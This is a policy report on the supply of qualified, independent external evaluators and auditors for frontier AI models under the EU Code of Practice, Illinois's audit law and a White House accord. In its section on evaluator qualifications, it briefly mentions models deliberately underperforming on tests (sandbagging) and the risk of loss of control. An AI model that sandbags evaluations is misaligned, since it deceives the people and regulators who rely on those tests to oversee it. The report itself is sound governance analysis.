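# Whether there are enough qualified independent AI evaluators to meet new legal requirements

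## What outside evaluators and auditors do, and what makes them independent and qualified

AI companies mostly test their own models and decide for themselves whether the models are safe to release. Outside checks have usually been voluntary and largely on the companies' terms. The European Union, the state of Illinois and the White House have now asked frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to bring in outsiders. The United Kingdom is trying to build up a market of firms that could do similar work.

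The new demand raises the question of whether enough organisations have the skill to examine these models and companies, and enough independence from them to report bad news. Some deadlines are short. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the White House accord behind this pledge defines neither who may do the work nor what independence requires, so two developers could meet it with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the objection does not depend on that interest.

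### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards hold. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks; red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave; and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task.

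Suppose an external evaluator gets three weeks of access to a model, through the interface that customers' software uses, and tries to make it help with new kinds of cyberattack. The evaluator fails and reports that it found no evidence the model can reliably do so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives almost exactly this as a sample conclusion for a light assessment. It also says that three weeks of such access will miss abilities that take sophisticated prompting to bring out, as well as anything the company chooses to hide.

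A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what a law, or its own published safety framework, says it must do. Illinois became the first US state to require one every year from large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer's framework must cover how it reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model. An auditor could check this without using the model, by picking one release, asking for the assessment and the minutes of the meeting that approved it, interviewing the people who signed off, and establishing whether the review came before or after the decision.

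A compliance audit and an evaluation can reach opposite conclusions about the same release. A developer may follow its framework exactly and still release a dangerous model because the framework's tests were weak. A compliance audit could pass that release, while a good evaluation would fail it. The reverse can happen when a developer skips half its own procedure but releases a harmless model.

Auditing and evaluation overlap in practice, and so do the terms for them. To judge the quality of a developer's own tests, an auditor may have to rerun them, which is evaluation. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to cover both, and Desai describes the White House accord as calling for auditors or evaluators. A developer therefore can't tell from the word "auditor" in an official document which service it has to buy.

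The distinction between evaluators and auditors matters because their skills differ. Accounting firms and cybersecurity assessors have long audited controls by reading policies, sampling records and interviewing staff, and Brundage and colleagues count them, along with law firms, among the possible providers of AI audits. Much of their method carries over, but Cooley (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that AI audits go further than familiar financial, security and privacy audits because someone must substantiate judgments about catastrophic risk and show that safeguards work.

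Testing a frontier model is a newer skill, and more can go wrong. Paskov and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a benchmark's questions changed the results substantially, and another study in which one benchmark's scores varied across ten identical runs. They also criticise Meta's safety tests of Llama 3, which measured how often the model complied with harmful requests but did not account for users who remove its safeguards with cheap further training. Somebody reviewing the paperwork could easily confirm that Meta ran its tests, but it takes a person who knows how people get around safeguards to notice that a test was missing.

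The shortage is worst for the gravest risks: help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks, and loss of control, where a model acts outside its developer's or user's control. Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts as small. They also found that most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the same access as ordinary users, which gives new entrants few chances to learn the work.

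### The parts of independence

An assessor is independent if it is free from ties and developer control that could bias its findings. It can be largely free from one of these influences but not another.

The most obvious ties between an assessor and a developer are financial. An assessor profits from a clean report if it owns shares in the developer or if its fee depends on the result. The Illinois law forbids both arrangements but leaves the developer to choose and pay its auditor. Brundage and colleagues think a fixed fee is not enough protection, because the auditor may still believe that its next contract, or continued access to models, depends on favourable findings. They point to financial auditing, where the Enron and Wirecard scandals showed the danger of auditors relying on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

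Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Frontier AI has very few potential clients. Even a firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord, and did no other work, would get at least a sixth of its fees (about 17%) from the largest of them, which is above both limits. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that the threshold may have to be higher in this field, or that audit firms may need plenty of other business.

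Shareholdings cause a similar problem for individuals. Many experts on frontier models hold equity in the companies that make them, and former employees of a private company cannot easily sell their shares at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

Earlier work for the developer creates a different bias. In Desai's example, a firm assesses safety controls it helped design, and so judges its own work. Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between assurance and consulting. They also regard a company's internal audit department as too close to the company to count as independent, even where it has some distance from the product teams.

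Staff move between developers and assessors in both directions, which can also weaken independence. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer, for example, has a reason to soften criticism of it. The standard remedy is a cooling-off period, a fixed wait before someone may move from one to the other. Because the field is so small, a long wait could rule out many of the people able to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would therefore allow recent employees to take on narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, under a lead auditor without the same ties. They concede that the lead auditor could end up merely putting their name to the subcontractor's work. Illinois partly addresses this risk by making the lead auditor sign the findings.

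An assessor with no financial or personal ties to the developer can still learn very little if the developer controls the scope of the work and access to the evidence. When developers share non-public information, they usually do so under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A narrow scope lets a company meet its commitments "in form but not in substance". For example, it could commission a test of one model's hacking ability, get a reassuring result and truthfully announce an independent assessment, even though the assessor never examined biological risk or the company's internal use of the model. Desai adds that customers may mistake the limited finding for an endorsement of the whole system.

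Publication is the last step in an evaluation, and control over it can undo the independence of the earlier steps. Some system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model, mention outside evaluators without naming them, so readers can't ask them for details. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a complete account of how a model helps with a pathogen would itself be dangerous. It therefore matters who decides what to remove. In Illinois the developer decides, and it generally has to describe and justify what it removed.

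### The parts of qualification

Evaluators first need to understand the risk they are assessing. Judging whether a model gives real help to somebody making a biological weapon takes a biologist, and even an excellent security researcher can't fill that role. Few organisations employ every kind of specialist, and Brundage and colleagues expect subcontracting to be common for some time, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result.

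Testing models is a separate skill, which the biologist may not have. Evaluators have to get a model to show the most it can do, using careful prompts, added software tools and sometimes further training. This is called elicitation. Test results can be falsely reassuring if elicitation is poor, if the model saw the test questions during training, or if it deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. Evaluators also have to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the public will get.

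An assessor with deep access is an attractive target for theft because it may handle unreleased models or detailed notes on how to defeat a safeguard. A developer with good security will hesitate to share these with an organisation whose security is weaker. Developers can require assessors to work on the developer's premises or on monitored devices. Brundage and colleagues also describe trials by Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute of secure enclaves, which are isolated computing environments meant to protect both sides' secrets. So far the trials have covered only small systems that are not in commercial use.

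Finally, the assessor needs enough staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they describe as very high uncertainty, that a light engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes weeks to a few months, while a more thorough one costs $1 million or more and takes several months. Even a light engagement occupies scarce specialists. If several developers face the same deadline, an excellent team that is already busy does not add to the supply of available assessors.

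### Who accredits whom

Customers and the public can rarely check all this for themselves, so in many industries a chain of institutions does it for them. A government recognises an accreditation body, which examines assessors and accredits those it finds competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. An accredited assessor then examines a company or product and certifies it if it meets the standard. In the United Kingdom, for instance, the government has appointed a single national accreditation body, UKAS, which accredits the firms that certify other companies' information security.

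Each accreditation has a limited scope. Accreditation to certify security management does not show that a firm can test a model for biological risk, even though the firm can truthfully advertise itself as accredited.

Much of this chain does not yet exist for frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems, and without criteria an accreditation body has little to examine an assessor against. Some US states have started on the official part of the chain. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes a California register of AI auditors and a Virginia study of how to license them. A register identifies who sells audits, but judging whether they do them well depends on standards that California has yet to write.

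### Strictness and supply

Each safeguard described above shrinks the pool of eligible evaluators. The pool could be very small after excluding people who own shares in a developer or recently worked for one, firms with consulting contracts, and firms without biologists or hardened security. Strict independence rules also disproportionately exclude highly skilled candidates, because many of the people who understand frontier models best learned about them while working at a frontier developer, and outside evaluators gain experience largely through access that developers grant.

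Looser tests of independence and expertise let more firms qualify, but a developer can then satisfy the rule by hiring a friendly generalist for a narrow review. This is nominal compliance, in which the developer meets the wording of the requirement but avoids the scrutiny it was meant to bring.

The trade-off may become less severe over time. An auditor's commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. If a cheap, shallow audit is enough to comply, a firm that has paid for specialists and good security loses the contract, and its competitors learn not to spend money on them. Strict rules could therefore enlarge the pool eventually, though they don't help a developer that needs an auditor this month. As a middle course, Brundage and colleagues would tolerate departures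 from the usual safeguards against conflicts of interest, given how few experts there are, provided the assessor justifies each departure and discloses it prominently. That keeps more people eligible, but it only works if somebody reads the disclosures and can act on them.

The table shows the situation in December 2026. A "systemic-risk model" is one subject to the EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models.

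| Source of demand | What it asks for | When | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluation of systemic-risk models under the AI Act; a Code of Practice adds external evaluators, with exceptions | Duties began in August 2025 | The Act binds; signing the code is voluntary |
| Illinois | A yearly independent compliance audit of large frontier developers | From 1 January 2028 | Yes |
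| White House accord | An external auditor for each of the six signatories | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing the work | No |
| United Kingdom | No outside assessment yet; a government roadmap supports a market for AI assurance | Roadmap published in September 2025; no date for a mandate | No |

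## The EU Code of Practice and its exception when no evaluator can be found

The EU asked for outside evaluators before Illinois or the White House did, and it wrote down what a developer may do if it can't find one. The request stems from the EU's AI Act. Article 55 requires a company that puts a systemic-risk model on the European market to evaluate the model and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could create. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations). These duties cover models released since 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

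The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes in more detail how developers can meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the final version in July 2025. A developer can sign and follow the Code, or show another way that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign hasn't promised to use outside evaluators, but it still has to persuade the Commission that its own assessment was good enough.

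The Code's promises about outside evaluators are in its safety and security chapter, one of three. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code as a whole. The European Commission says most companies with systemic-risk models have signed the Code and are using it to assess and reduce systemic risks.

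In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the training threshold within a few years.

Even 5 to 15 companies would create a fair amount of work. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter calls for external evaluation of each. If every company released one new model, they would need 20 to 60 evaluations, although one evaluator could cover several risks and the Code's exceptions would remove some. Signatories also generally have to reassess their most capable models every six months if those models have changed,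 though they may reuse the parts of the last assessment that still hold.

### What the AI Office can enforce

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year, until its powers began on 2 August 2026. It exercises them through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The Office can demand information and access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Act appears to have been broken.

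So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for companies with systemic-risk models. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

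The Office has few people to check what developers report. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put its evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. The drafting chairs had wanted 100 in its AI safety unit. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, the groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results. The rules on outside evaluators have the same weakness, because the developer makes most of the judgments and reports them to the Office.

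### Who counts as qualified and independent

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter requires a signatory to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, unless one of two exceptions applies. The signatory also runs its own tests. This testing takes place during the full risk assessment that the signatory must complete before release.

To be adequately qualified, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk, together with skill and experience in testing models. It also needs suitable information security, and it must agree to protect commercial secrets if the work requires access to them. The drafters did not say how much expertise is significant. Appendix 3.4 offers some guidance by listing indicative qualifications for evaluation teams:

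- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for that risk which is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

An evaluator needs to meet only one of these criteria, and they are only indicative. That is a fairly low bar for a team that might have to decide whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen. The developer may also accept the evaluator's own statement that it has enough staff.

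The chapter's glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory", or on its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to ensure this. The definition covers most of the ties that worry auditors, but it sets no numerical limits. If an evaluator gets 40% of its income from one developer, far above the warning levels used in other professions, the developer could still argue that the evaluator is not financially dependent because it would survive without the contract. The definition also doesn't explicitly address shares held by individual evaluators, or people who worked for the developer last year.

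*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum about evaluators who work inside a company, defines independence more strictly than the Code. Its signatories, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations, would exclude any organisation that frontier companies own or govern, or that does other significant business with them. They would also forbid payment that depends on the findings and give the evaluator full editorial control. A firm that tests a developer's model while selling the developer a large consulting project would fail the letter's conditions, whereas under the Code its independence would depend on whether the consulting made it dependent on the developer.

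The developer applies these definitions itself. Before release, it sends the AI Office a Model Report, which must explain its choice of evaluator "based on the qualification criteria". Those criteria are expertise, security and confidentiality. The developer doesn't have to explain in the report why the evaluator is independent, so a developer with a weak case for independence could leave it out unless the Office asked.

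A developer must give the evaluator it appoints adequate access, information, time and other resources. Where appropriate, access includes the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluator's test inputs or the model's replies without permission, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test and train the model for it. These terms go well beyond the customer-level access that most evaluators get. The Future of Life Institute (2026) noted, in comments on a draft of the Commission's enforcement rules, that customer-level access doesn't let evaluators examine a model's internals.

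### The exception for a similar model

A developer can skip external evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk, so the new model might be exempt for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

The new model has to meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm. Its scores on quick general and risk-specific benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also have no other good reason, including any known difference between the models, to think the risk has materially increased. The developer has to leave a wide safety margin for measurement error and for what it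 doesn't know about the reference model.

The clause makes sense when a company releases a smaller, cheaper version of a model it has already assessed. A second full evaluation would take up scarce specialists' time and probably find little. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, presents the clause as one way the Code focuses on frontier models, but also calls it "pretty broad ranging".

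The weak point is the choice of reference model. Any model released before the Code's publication can serve, even if no outsider has ever tested it, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This matters less now than in 2025, because a new flagship model will easily outscore one released before July of that year. But a newer model can also become a reference once it has completed the Code's full risk assessment and the AI Office has received its report, even if the developer found no external evaluator for it. A flagship released without outside testing could therefore exempt the smaller models that follow it. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

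### The exception for a failed search

The second exception covers a developer that wants an evaluator but fails to appoint one. It applies if the developer made "early search efforts", such as "a public call open for 20 business days", and promptly notified the evaluators it identified.

The words "such as" make the public call of twenty business days an example. A shorter call, or a private search with no public call, could also qualify. The glossary supports this reading because it defines "including" as introducing a minimum, and the drafters used "such as" here instead.

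A developer that relies on the exception must take account of the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The Code already requires a safety margin in that decision, to allow for problems such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities, and the lack of outside testing is a reason to widen it. Suppose the developer's own tests suggest that the model gives just short of the help a novice would need to make a biological weapon. That result might be acceptable if an outside evaluator agreed with it, but otherwise the developer might have to add safeguards, restrict access or wait.

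The drafters did not say how large the adjustment should be, however, and did not require the developer to delay the release or search again for an evaluator. A company that already believed its model was comfortably safe could add some uncertainty, reach the same conclusion and release the model.

A developer that uses the exception must justify doing so in its Model Report. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the developer sends an interim version. This must give the reasons for going ahead, including whether and how external evaluators influenced the decision, but it need not justify having none. The Office could therefore learn how the search for evaluators failed as late as three weeks after the model's release.

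The public may never learn that a signatory looked for a qualified independent evaluator and failed to find one. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A summary must describe the results and the safeguards at a high level, but the publication rule does not specifically require it to mention a failed search.

Even when the exception applies, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 business days. Outsiders can use this access to do some of the missing evaluation, but by then the model is on the market, and no one is required to evaluate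 it.

### A search on terms nobody accepts

Suppose a developer plans to release a new flagship model in six weeks. It posts a call on its website for an outside evaluator to test whether the model helps with biological weapons, and leaves the call open for 20 business days. The evaluator would get five days with the model through the customer interface, with every safeguard on. The fee would be $50,000, a sixth of the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a light assessment. The developer would decide whether the evaluator could publish anything.

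Three organisations read the terms. One has no free staff before the release, and the other two refuse. The developer reports that it searched for four weeks without success, widens its safety margin a little and releases the model on schedule.

The developer's biggest problem is the requirement to search "early". Under the Code, four weeks is an appropriate time for most evaluations, but the developer's call closes two weeks before the release, so even an ideal candidate who applied on the last day could not finish in time. A four-week call followed by four weeks of testing takes eight weeks, without any time to negotiate a contract. The drafters left "early" undefined, but asked readers to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A search that starts too late for the evaluation to happen doesn't serve that purpose.

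The Code requires developers to notify "identified evaluators", but the phrase is unclear. It could mean telling known evaluators that the search is under way, or promptly telling suitable applicants that the developer wants them. On the first reading, a developer that knows of several biosecurity evaluators can't just put a notice on its website and wait.

The terms of access are harder to judge. The developer offered five days of access through a customer interface, far less than an evaluator should get under the Code. It could answer that it owes the full resources only to an evaluator it has appointed, and that it appointed nobody. The AI Office could reply that the exception is for developers who fail to find an evaluator "despite" their efforts, and that this one failed because of the terms it offered. The Office has the better argument, but the Code's wording leaves the question open.

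Appendix 3.5 does not require developers to offer evaluators a reasonable fee, and nothing in it clearly rules out a low one. It does say that evaluators should have adequate staffing and engineering budgets, which might give the AI Office grounds to object to a low fee.

The Code would probably also let the developer keep its veto over publication. Its definition of independence protects the evaluator's conclusions and recommendations but does not mention publishing them. The reporting rules mention evaluators keeping "control over the publication of their findings", but only to limit what the developer must attach to its Model Report. The cap of 30 business days on delaying publication is in the rules on testing after release.

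Now suppose the developer has better legal advice and starts searching four months before release. It writes to six evaluators and offers each of them 20 business days with the least restricted version of the model. It keeps the $50,000 fee and the veto, and all six refuse. The developer has complied with the Code's wording by searching early, notifying the evaluators it knew of and offering the access that the Code describes. The Office could still object that the search was not serious, but it would have to rely on the Code's purpose. Such nominal compliance is easier in a busy market, because evaluators with plenty of other work will turn down poor terms sooner.

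A developer that doesn't want an evaluator could also turn away a qualified one and report that it found nobody suitable. The standards are vague, and the developer initially decides whether an applicant has "significant" expertise or "appropriate" security. The AI Office does not have to approve that decision before the model is released.

### interface's proposal and the case for flexibility

interface, a European think tank on technology policy, had proposed a firmer version of the exception while the Code was in its third draft. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wanted assessment by outsiders to be the default, with an exemption only if a developer could find no qualified assessor within a four-week search. They argued that testing a model leaves the tester a lot of discretion over method, so a company that tests itself is setting its own exam and then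 marking it. They also pointed out that EU law already requires outside assessment of such ordinary products as syringes and boilers.

Soder and Oueslati proposed the exemption because there were few evaluators. They intended the default to increase that number, because new organisations could expect customers. They also wanted the AI Office to run an accreditation scheme so that developers could trust evaluators with their secrets, and they asked the Office and member states to fund some of the growth through grants and competitions.

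The final text keeps the default and the idea of a search, but gives four weeks only as an example of how long the search should last. It also adds the exemption for similar models, which interface had not proposed. It goes further than interface's short summary of its plan by requiring the search to be early and the developer to account for the missing evaluation. It leaves out accreditation. The Act relies on notified bodies to check some high-risk AI systems, but the Code has no equivalent for systemic-risk models. On financial help, the Code states only that smaller companies may ask the AI Office for support.

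Companies that lobbied on the drafts of the Code argued that compulsory third-party assessment went beyond the Act. Some proposed that the Code should only encourage it, and only when a model added new risks, the developer lacked the expertise to assess them, and a qualified assessor was available. They also objected to the access that evaluators would get, because developers usually give access to a few chosen assessors under strict security and confidentiality rules.

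The final exceptions resemble two of those three conditions. A developer can skip external evaluation if its model adds no new risk or if no evaluator is available. The drafters did not adopt the condition about expertise, so a developer with an excellent internal team still needs outside evaluators. That was probably the most important condition to leave out, since every frontier developer can claim to have such a team.

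The Decoder quoted the Code's first draft as requiring "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and that draft named the AI Office as a possible tester. The final appendix requires the developer to find an evaluator outside the AI Office. The chairs wrote only that the chapter had involved difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints".

There is a good argument for allowing an exception. If the Code had none, the few teams able to test for biological risk could delay a release just by being busy, and developers would be tempted to hire whoever was free. An honest report that nobody suitable was available is more useful than a clean result from an evaluator who didn't know what to look for. Each extra team given deep access to a model also adds to the security risk.

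These reasons justify excusing a developer that has made a reasonable offer, but they don't explain why the drafters left the terms of the offer open. The drafters could have limited the exception to developers that had offered adequate time, access and pay, which would have put very little burden on an honest company.

### The AI Office begins to score evaluators

The AI Office has since started work on the definitions. On 12 June 2026 it invited experts to apply for a workshop, planned for 15 July, on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) was open to individuals and organisations until 21 June. Applicants needed experience of high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models and their systemic risks, a good record of writing on how to govern such evaluations, or both.

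The workshop covered evaluators that developers hire under the Code. It left out the requirements for members of the Commission's scientific panel and for the experts the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf.

The Office published the outcome on 21 October. It had selected 20 organisations for the workshop, and experts from 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Those numbers are a poor guide to the supply of qualified evaluators, because an organisation could qualify for the workshop by writing well about evaluation without having tested a model.

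At the workshop, the Office proposed a way to score evaluators on qualification and independence. Participants generally liked the proposal but asked for clarifications. They also suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence, the parts of the Code's definition that most need such criteria. The Office responded in a written report, which it says gives its current view and may change.

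Scores could make the failed-search exception harder to abuse. The Office could publish a list of evaluators with good scores for assessing biological risk. If a developer then reported that it had found no evaluator, the Office could ask which ones on the list it had approached and what terms it had offered. A developer would also find it harder to dismiss a high-scoring applicant as unqualified. But a score doesn't show whether an evaluator has staff available, and a developer could still offer terms that every evaluator on the list would refuse.

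The Office has also not settled who would grade evaluators in the most demanding cases. On 27 November, sixteen months after the Code's publication, it announced another workshop, for January 2027, on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders get access like an employee's over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether public tiers of qualification would be useful, who could grade the evaluators (possibly a regulator such as the Office itself), and how to give evaluators credit for confidential work. The workshop may also cover cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators.

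### The Network of Evaluators and the Commission's own experts

The AI Office already has a Network of Evaluators, but membership is not a qualification. Its members are the people and organisations that agreed to join when they took part in a workshop in December 2024 or April 2025. The European Commission describes the network as a group of research institutions, businesses and public bodies that works to improve the scientific methods for evaluating general-purpose models. Soder and Oueslati had wanted the Office to accredit the network's members. In the June call, the only benefit of membership was a shorter application form, and only for members who could also show that they focused on the workshop's topic.

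The scientific panel is more selective, with up to 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel mainly advises the AI Office on enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, and it can formally alert the Office to a possible systemic risk. Members serve as individuals and can't delegate the work. The European Commission (2025) also planned a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but weren't appointed.

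The panel's composition reflects political as well as technical needs. At least 80% of its members must come from the EU and the European countries associated with its single market, with one to three from each country. That leaves at most 12 places for experts from elsewhere, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

Under Article 92 of the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can pick them through an open call, keep a standing list for later use, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. These experts can get much better access than a developer might offer under the Code. The Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal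 what the experts are testing.

The test of independence is also more specific. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the appointment.

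If a developer reports that it could not find an evaluator, the Commission could demand access and send its own experts. But it would be recruiting from the same small field, and an organisation's contracts to test models for developers under the Code count against it when the Commission is looking for independent experts.

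## Illinois: the first US law to require annual outside audits of frontier developers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to have outsiders check whether they obeyed the law and kept their own published safety promises. This differs from the EU's Code of Practice, under which outsiders test models. The requirement applies to every company above the Act's thresholds, with no exception for a developer that can't find an auditor.

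California and New York had already passed similar laws, which require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers must describe their own policy but don't have to undergo an audit. Akerman, another law firm, finds that neither state yet has a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

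New York initially passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, three technology trade groups argued that audits were premature without certified auditors, audit methods or settled safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, and it passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

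The table, based on Latham & Watkins' comparison, shows how close the three laws otherwise are.

| | Illinois | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | Every year | None | Every two years |
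| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together set a de facto national standard because developers will operate their models in all three states. If so, the Illinois audit requirement will in practice cover the leading American developers wherever they are based.

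### Who must hire an auditor, and by when

Only a "large frontier developer" needs an auditor, meaning a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The number of such companies could grow quickly. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, argued that $500 million will not be much money as the industry expands, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. He also worried about companies that adapt other people's open models. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly counts the original training run towards a modified model's total, but a large bank that fine-tunes an open frontier model could argue that it used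 almost none of that computing power itself. A May draft tried to define when such a company counts as a developer, but legislators dropped the passage. If these companies do count, Illinois may need far more auditors than it would for the handful of famous AI laboratories alone.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, if that is later. The company must retain an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that signed its first contract in December 2028 and gave the auditor six months could plausibly publish the result in the summer of 2029. That would spread a small profession's work over a longer period, but the public would wait three years from the Act's signing for a first report.

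Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on how serious the violation is. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a thorough assessment to cost, so a developer that skipped its first audit might save as much as it paid in penalties. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3%. The lawsuit and the publicity would probably hurt the developer more than the penalty.

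### How the auditor clauses got into the bill

The first version of the audit duty specified almost nothing about the auditor. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, required only that a third party audit "consistent with best practices". Two days later John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, told a committee that he saw nothing to prohibit his next-door neighbour from being the auditor.

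Six days later, the bill's sponsor filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) with tests of competence and independence. The final Act repeats these tests word for word. CNHI reported that the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, had all made recommendations or requests for that week's amendments.

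### Standards and competence

Section 10(d) of the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants call their profession's rules for auditing financial statements "generally accepted auditing standards". If legislators meant those rules, accounting firms would have an advantage, because most AI evaluators would have to learn them. The rules cover how to plan an audit and document evidence, but not what a good safety process for a frontier model looks like.

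Legislators may instead have meant whatever standards the field accepts for this kind of audit. The field has not yet agreed on detailed criteria, so auditors would have little to follow. TechNet, a technology trade group, still objected after the second amendment that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the emergency management agency, which administers the Act, could publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

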